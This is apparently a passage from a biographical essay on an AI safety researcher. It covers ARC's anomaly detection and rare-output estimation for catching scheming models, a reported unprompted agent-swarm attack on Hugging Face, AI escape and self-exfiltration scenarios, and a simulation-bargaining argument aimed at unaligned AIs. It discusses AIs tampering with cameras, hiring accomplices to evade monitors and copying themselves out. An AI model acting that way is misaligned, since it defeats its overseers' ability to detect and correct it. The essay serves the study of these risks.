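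The same phrase came up in LPE. Suppose a model turns catastrophic on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The right number depends on how people write prompts. ARC again said that its estimate only had to match the model's knowledge, and Matolcsi could find two meanings for this. The first, which he admitted he was repeating from half-remembered conversations, had something to do with the probabilities that training had built into the network. The second was a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal to attack was to appear. Getting at that estimate would mean solving ELK, the problem that LPE was supposed to help with.

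Christiano's reply gives the phrase a clearer meaning. ARC would use ordinary machine learning to learn facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives correct results, until these facts were enough to predict the model's loss. Since training works by lowering that loss, the facts should include everything that training could have taught the model about its environment. According to the staff member's account, samples from the environment can be trusted but samples from the model can't, because gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people and nothing has shaped nature that way.

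In the simplest case, a measurement follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. About one measurement in 740 exceeds 3. Estimating that probability by counting how many of 1,000 samples exceed 3 gives a typical error of about 86%. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the probability from the curve, cuts the error to about 10%. This improvement depends on knowing the curve's shape, and nobody knows the shape of the distribution of prompts people send to a chatbot. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan.

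Matolcsi also worried about explanations that rest on an agent's goals. People expect a shop to have food on its shelves because the staff are competent and it is their job, even without knowing where the food comes from. One could likewise explain what happens in the vault by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, but this is equally true whether the AI honestly guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. If the AI builds another AI or hires people, some reasoning of this kind seems unavoidable. Christiano agreed that nobody could then be sure the new AI was aligned, and said that ARC offers no guarantee about later systems, only methods that an AI could use when building them. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves open how much an explanation may rely on the goals of hired people.

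### False alarms and accomplices

Matolcsi's main objection to MAD was that it would raise false alarms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples, to take a diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras correctly show the diamond, but for an unusual reason. Others at ARC agreed that such cases would set off alarms, but expected them only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi thought an unfamiliar drill might also set off an alarm.

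ARC's proposed solution relied on the fact that half-finished tampering leaves the cameras inconsistent with each other. If someone deletes half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest guard's actions may make the diamond disappear, but all the cameras will show that it has gone.

Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several gaps. Thirty actions have over a billion subsets, though he expected an efficient search to solve this. A robber who also tampers with cameras could make an honest guard look guilty, because when the guard defends only half the cameras, the robber can alter the others. ARC had no solution to this. The AI could also have another AI or hired people do the tampering. If half the steps in hiring them were deleted, they would probably do either the whole job or none of it, so the cameras would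 still agree.

ARC's answer to the last point, as Matolcsi understood it, was to delete parts of the explanation instead of actions. One part would be "The hired people will tamper with the first camera", and another would be the same claim about the second camera. But an honest guard's success also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi did not know whether the rest of the explanation would stay coherent if that fact were deleted.

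MAD might also miss a sudden betrayal. A schemer behaves well in training to gain power, and it attacks for the same reason, so the attack may not count as unusual. ARC has largely stopped defending this part of the plan. In the 2026 account, the staff member lists MAD as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and says that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, though many at ARC remain optimistic. Matolcsi had more hope of getting useful techniques from MAD than from LPE.

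### Testing the estimates

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe might be too small to use in training. An old example of Christiano's is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, so testers cannot fool it with fake ones. Testers could include the real factors only by an extremely lucky guess, so the estimated chance of catastrophe would be so low that training the model to reduce it would have almost no effect. According to *Low Probability Estimation*, ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases but had not proposed one.

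Matolcsi doubted that LPE would work even in ordinary cases. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending.

ARC's experiments tested a much easier task. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of input to find the true rates, then picked up to 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method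 was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

The method closest to ARC's ideas was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It splits the model's internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, which turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The main competitors were two kinds of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is 0 for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average scores were as follows, with lower being better:

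| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Simple bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, choosing each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Matolcsi, whom Wu and Hilton thank for theoretical contributions, called this a negative result for ARC's methods, though not a conclusive one. The detailed scores support his view. QLD beat both kinds of importance sampling in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, and its lead over a constant guess was smaller for larger models. It improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so Wu and Hilton blamed the assumption of independence.

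They remained interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. This is infeasible for a function like SHA-256, which scrambles any input into 256 bits, but the probability that a random input produces a chosen output is easy to estimate at 1 in 2^256.

Later work makes the result look less bad for methods that use a model's internal states. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high. Parulekar and Liu's method searches among internal states instead of inputs. On a score that penalises overestimates and underestimates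 about equally, it beat all the older methods on two models and tied with QLD on the third. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, as they might be in a safety test. But both methods extrapolate from samples of the model's behaviour, so neither provides the kind of explanation ARC is looking for.

### Results since the posts

ARC's main result since then does avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the averages of the inputs, how the inputs vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth with n neurons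 per layer, if the required accuracy is high enough, the method can reach it with about n times less computation than sampling.

With two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling that used the same amount of computing. With four layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. The method did especially well on rare events. With the computing needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure.

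This is good evidence for the first part of the new plan, in which π can be empty because a random network has no structure to explain. Trained networks do have structure, and Wu and colleagues leave both trained networks and inputs from real data as open problems. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. ARC has since launched a contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

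In 2025, Matolcsi said he would change his mind if ARC found one method that explained several networks trained on different simple tasks. Such a result would extremely surprise him and give him some hope that the method could also cope with empirical regularities. The random networks do not meet that test because they are untrained.

In 2026, Christiano put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete at about 10%, the low end of the 10–20% that Matolcsi had reported from his time there. He thought it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that they are almost as easy to find as the behaviour they explain. He also saw a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to argue about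 it.

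## The European AI Office and later public views

Matolcsi had never come to believe in ARC's plan. When he finally applied elsewhere, he got offers from the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. He had also begun a work trial at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. He thought Redwood would probably make him an offer too, but he ended the trial early when he decided the EU job was better.

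*If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options* also lists grant-making, journalism and "crazy acausal trade stuff" (acausal trade is bargaining between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other) as options. Matolcsi also thought about going home to Hungary to start a small research group with old friends who were better at coding. They would have lived on Eastern European salaries and run one simple experiment after another, many of them repeats of famous results.

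He described this idea in a later short post, after Ryan Greenblatt, a leading AI safety researcher, had published three experiments of roughly this kind. Greenblatt found that recent language models benefited from meaningless filler text before an answer and could combine two facts without writing down the steps, whereas older models gained nothing from the filler and had trouble combining facts. The third experiment measured how long a task models can complete without visible reasoning. Matolcsi was glad of the results but thought that an eager beginner could have got them earlier. A commenter with hiring experience replied that replications would not have counted as strong evidence of research skill, which may be why beginners avoid them. Another comment quoted someone who would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did only replications.

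### Enforcement as a job

According to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026), the EU AI Act has let the Commission, which includes the AI Office, evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market since 2 August 2026. Since that date, the Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

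Matolcsi took the job because he thought it was important, and expected not to enjoy it. About a year and a half after his job search, he wrote that he had been very wrong and liked regulatory enforcement more than ARC, MATS, his finance internship or mathematical research. He had assumed that research was the most interesting work without having tried anything else. He compared the new job to a complex strategic board game in which a player with few cards can win more by playing them well, and he encouraged EU citizens to apply. No public source links him to a particular investigation, and his posts give only his personal views.

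One commenter doubted that the EU could do anything, arguing that American companies made all the leading models and the US had about 80% of the world's computing power, so young graduates should quit their studies and move there. A reply, possibly from Matolcsi himself, pointed out that the EU is a huge market and that its rules apply to every company, American or Chinese, that places a frontier model on it. This is a good answer for products. It gives less reason for hope about models that a company keeps for its own use or is still testing, and the incidents that worried Matolcsi in the summer of 2026 happened during tests.

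### Would politicians act on a warning?

Matolcsi had long thought that AI safety researchers should give very high priority to catching AIs in the act of trying to escape or take over. This idea is part of the case for *AI control*, the study of how to monitor and restrict AIs that may be working against their developers. He began to doubt the idea after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic also found and disclosed incidents of its own. Matolcsi was glad that the companies had published so much. Some politicians noticed, but he saw no sign of decisive action.

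Matolcsi wasn't sure that a worse incident would have more effect. To a politician, an AI that gains unauthorised internet access and an AI that nearly copies itself out of the company may both sound like "the AI escaped". An AI that secretly keeps itself running inside the company's data centre is even harder to explain. He asked what was supposed to happen after such a discovery. Would the heads of AI companies become frightened enough to call the President, or would scientific advisers persuade politicians that this time was different? He suggested asking important people to sign a statement in advance saying which near miss should start international negotiations on a pause. He thought work on control and monitoring should get lower priority if nobody had a plausible plan for responding to such a discovery.

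Someone replied that the original aim had been technical, since catching an AI in the act would improve researchers' chances of fixing the problem. They added that building political will had turned out slightly easier than expected, even with Congress in recess. The technical aim is a reason to continue the work whatever politicians do. But catching an AI helps only if the developer takes the time to learn from it, and a company in a close race may not.

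The incident did persuade one chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: the incident, and how much AI was speeding up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by their governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone.

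Matolcsi wrote a response to an essay in which Amodei advocates global coordination, probably this one. Amodei proposed slowing AI development without halting it, but Matolcsi's other writing makes clear that he would prefer countries to agree to pause it altogether. He thinks cooperation between the US and China is unlikely, but plausible enough to plan for and valuable enough to push for. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of the future of AI, takes a similar view. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) complained that Amodei's second essay hardly mentioned international coordination. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

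### After one side has won

Matolcsi's *pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) is about what to do if there is no early pause. By military unipolarity he means a situation in which one country, one coalition or a misaligned AI has something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. He thinks this is likely within our lifetime, because the alternative seems strange. Hostile powers would have to keep arming against each other forever, through every advance in AI and out into space, without any of them gaining a decisive lead and using it. He finds unipolarity alarming, but thinks that once it arrives, there is nobody left to race against and so much less of an excuse for hurrying towards superintelligence. He wants whoever is in charge then to pause for a long time.

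The post works through several scenarios by the AI Futures Project, whose proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 was the subject of Axios' *First look* (2026). In one, Plan A, the US and China slow down together, and countries eventually hand power to AIs they trust. Matolcsi noticed that the scenario never explains what happens to nuclear missiles. All nine nuclear powers would have to go along with the plan, and new science could eventually let small countries build terrible weapons too.

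Matolcsi doubts that voters would accept defence alone. When he asked a prominent safety researcher how a superintelligence would protect people from bioweapons, the researcher first suggested big, comfortable bunkers, then nanobots injected into everyone. Americans who needed injections because of a bioweapons programme in, say, Eritrea would ask why nobody had stopped it. Matolcsi therefore expects the coalition to use AI to watch for such weapons everywhere. Countries that joined would keep their sovereignty in other matters. Nuclear powers might get extra resources for disarming, and if one refused, bee-sized drones might fly in and cut the wires of its bombs.

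The AI Futures Project gives a 40% chance to two other scenarios, in which the US and China race each other and go to war. The war might wreck AI development on both sides, or leave a victor who can disarm everyone else. In the second case, Matolcsi asks the same question about the victor as about the coalition: why go on to superintelligence?

He argues that keeping the peace requires much less of an AI than going on to superintelligence does. The AI would have to stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and stop major powers from invading each other. He would trust some people to do this if their minds could be copied a billion times, and he thinks a few years of careful work might produce human-level AIs that are about as trustworthy. Going on to superintelligence requires AIs that can build trustworthy successors, which then build their own, while their ways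 of thinking change beyond what humans can follow. The AIs might also become so persuasive that the idea of getting impartial advice from them stops making sense.

A commenter objected that humans would no longer have the choice by then, and that either the AIs would be aligned well enough to manage the next step or humanity would already have lost. Matolcsi answered by imagining AIs about as smart and well-meaning as the average researcher at an AI company today. He said that with clever checks and balances, he would trust a large number of them to keep an oath to human democracy, but he would be much more afraid to let them decide when to build something smarter.

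This is a real difference, but it does not make the first hand-over any safer. Matolcsi says that for the peace to be stable, the AIs must be strong enough that humans can no longer fight them off, though the major powers might keep the right to switch them off by unanimous agreement. A pause after the hand-over would come too late if the first AIs were untrustworthy.

Another commenter questioned whether unipolarity was coming at all, recalling Bertrand Russell's prediction, around 1950, that by 2000 the world would have a global war, a world government or a collapse in population. Matolcsi first defended Russell, putting the chance of nuclear war or something close to world government by 2000 at about 50%. He later agreed that Russell had been "pretty wrong", and attributed the error to a slowdown in technology. Nobody managed to build a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, so neither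 side could win. He expects AI to end the slowdown. The commenter gave some of the credit to the treaty that limited missile defences. If that is right, rivals can sometimes keep a balance of power stable by agreement, which weakens Matolcsi's forecast.

He accepts that a pause could also last too long. He suggests setting deadlines in advance, perhaps with the next increase in AI capabilities after 100 years and the first ship to colonise the stars after 200, unless 80% of people vote against it. When a commenter proposed spending five years studying the AIs before going further, Matolcsi replied that five to ten years is only about two election cycles. He would rather let people raise a generation of children in a richer world, then perhaps use some genetic engineering, and leave later steps such as merging with machines to their descendants.

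All this depends on who is in charge. In a separate post, Matolcsi said he had looked for a king or dictator who gave up power because he realised his past actions were evil, and had found none. He found only two criminals who had a change of heart while still successful, and he was suspicious of one of their stories. This made him less optimistic that superintelligent advisers would greatly improve today's dictators. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that a dictator who repents loses his allies at once without gaining his enemies' forgiveness. If so, a ruler with no enemies left to fear might find it easier to repent, though Matolcsi's search can't show that.

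### Paying an AI to spare the Earth

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea that an AI might behave well because it suspects it is in a simulation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi turned this idea into a concrete proposal for worlds where an AI takes over.

If humanity aligns a superintelligence and goes on to control a large part of the universe, people could use a tiny share of it to simulate civilisations that are about to build powerful AI, well enough that a young AI could not tell the simulation from reality. When an unaligned AI took over in one of these simulations, the simulators would watch what it did. To pass the test, it would have to leave the humans in peace, prevent other dangerous AIs, and change its own code so that it could never harm people on Earth, all before it became smart enough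 to find out whether its world was real. The simulators would give an AI that passed ten planets in the real universe, while one that failed could expect at most a server to run on.

Now suppose that an unaligned AI takes over in our world. It knows that people planned such tests, and it can't rule out that it is in one. By sparing humanity, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is a simulation. For an AI that values every planet equally, this is worth doing if the chance of being in a simulation is more than 1 in 11.

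The simulators can raise that chance by running more simulations. Suppose one in 1,000 civilisations like ours keeps control of its AI, and this one runs 10,000 simulations. There are then 999 real AIs and 10,000 simulated ones deciding what to do with the humans. An AI in this position should think it is about 91% likely to be simulated. If all the simulated AIs pass, the simulators have to hand over 100,000 planets, which is very little for a civilisation with many galaxies.

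Matolcsi wrote the post partly to argue against Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had claimed in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that simulation arguments would not save humanity. Matolcsi agreed with him about weaker schemes, such as those offering the AI less than they ask it to give up. Soares's stronger objection, made in the comments on that post, was that the outcome might already be almost settled. If winning from here would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips in a row, humanity wins in only about one in 4×10²² versions of its future, and the winners could hardly secure a single star for the losers even by offering everything they own.

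In reply, Matolcsi asked why the count should start from the present. Versions of Earth that diverged 200 years ago, or other civilisations similar to ours, could also come up with the plan, and some of them may have been far more competent. Those that succeeded could simulate civilisations less competent than their own, so an AI that took over from hopeless humans could not conclude that its world was real. This is a good answer to the 75 coin flips, but it requires the AI to see these civilisations as likely simulators, and it is hard to know whether an AI with unfamiliar ways of thinking would.

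The AI might also lose more than one planet. Turning the whole Earth into a factory could be the fastest way to spread into space, and during any delay the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. Competition from aliens might raise the loss to at most one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families to make one part in ten million available to offer in exchange. Soares had suggested that the winners might prefer to use the planets for themselves, but a small group could supply the resources for the plan, and Matolcsi says he would contribute a lot of his own.

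He doesn't consider this a reliable defence. An AI might kill many people in its hurry to win, refuse to take simulations seriously, or want something that no decent simulator could give it. The simulations could also contain beings who suffer, so he would allow them only if every one of those beings ended up glad to exist. He concluded that the argument is a strong case against being more than 80% sure that AI will kill literally everyone. The argument supports this modest conclusion better than it supports any particular estimate of the chance of survival.

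### Bob and the billion farmers

For an AI, whether it is simulated is a question about which of many similar beings it is. Such questions belong to *anthropics*, the study of what people can infer from their own existence and position in the world. Matolcsi later wrote a sequence of posts looking for a single framework for anthropics, the meaning of probability, the origin of priors (what a reasoner believes before seeing any evidence) and ethics in an infinite universe. Adding things up stops working when there are infinitely many of them. If the universe already has infinitely many apple trees, planting another doesn't increase the number, even though it seems good to plant one. Matolcsi discusses UDASSA, an existing proposal that gives each moment of experience a weight, which halves with every extra bit needed to describe that moment. This keeps the total finite.

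Matolcsi also wrote a shorter argument for friends who asked why they were not fish if most conscious beings on Earth are fish. In it, Bob agrees to an operation that will create a billion copies of him. All but one will wake up as powerless farmers on isolated islands. The last will wake up holding the Sword of the Chosen One, and the fate of the world will depend on what he does. Before the operation, Bob and a friend make a plan for that copy. The operation goes as expected, but the copy with the sword does not carry out the plan. He wonders why he isn't a farmer, and starts to suspect that there were fewer farmers than he thought.

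His friend, watching from outside, would be furious. They both knew that exactly one copy would get the sword, so the copy has learned nothing that should change the plan. Matolcsi concludes that people asking how surprised to be should imagine their current *decision* as a random draw from all decisions, weighted by importance, rather than their experience as a random draw from all conscious experiences. On that view, it isn't surprising to be a human at a turning point in history instead of a fish, and it would be a mistake to infer from this that fish aren't conscious.

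The rule still allows for other kinds of surprise. Matolcsi would still want to re-examine his beliefs if they implied that he was the most handsome man on Earth and also had the prettiest voice, because that is rare even among people who make important decisions. He also warned that someone who has already treated important situations as more likely should not multiply by importance again when calculating expected value.

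Several commenters were unconvinced. One asked why wasting time on surprise should matter more than getting the facts right, since whether fish are conscious may itself affect important decisions. Another changed the story so that a coin flip decides whether Bob has the operation or just plays a realistic video game in which he seems to be the Chosen One, and he remembers none of this. If Bob finds the sword in his hand and treats himself as a random copy, the game is a billion times more likely than the operation. Matolcsi replied that if Bob wants to improve the world, he should act as if the operation happened, because everything depends on him if it did and he loses nothing that matters if it didn't.

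A follow-up comment accepted this for the game but raised a more practical problem, which is the most serious objection. People who wrongly believe they are chosen far outnumber those who really are, and they can do a lot of harm. Ignoring the possibility of error is harmless in a video game, but a deluded person's decisions have real consequences, so they also count as important under Matolcsi's weighting. Someone who seems to be at a turning point in history therefore has a good reason to check before acting.

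Matolcsi set aside the case in which Bob cares only about what happens to himself, saying that this kind of selfishness is not very coherent. This affects the simulation argument, because in 2024 he had expected the best bargain from an AI that cared only about its own survival and so would want to maximise its chance of not being shut down. If such selfishness makes little sense, it is hard to say what that AI would do.
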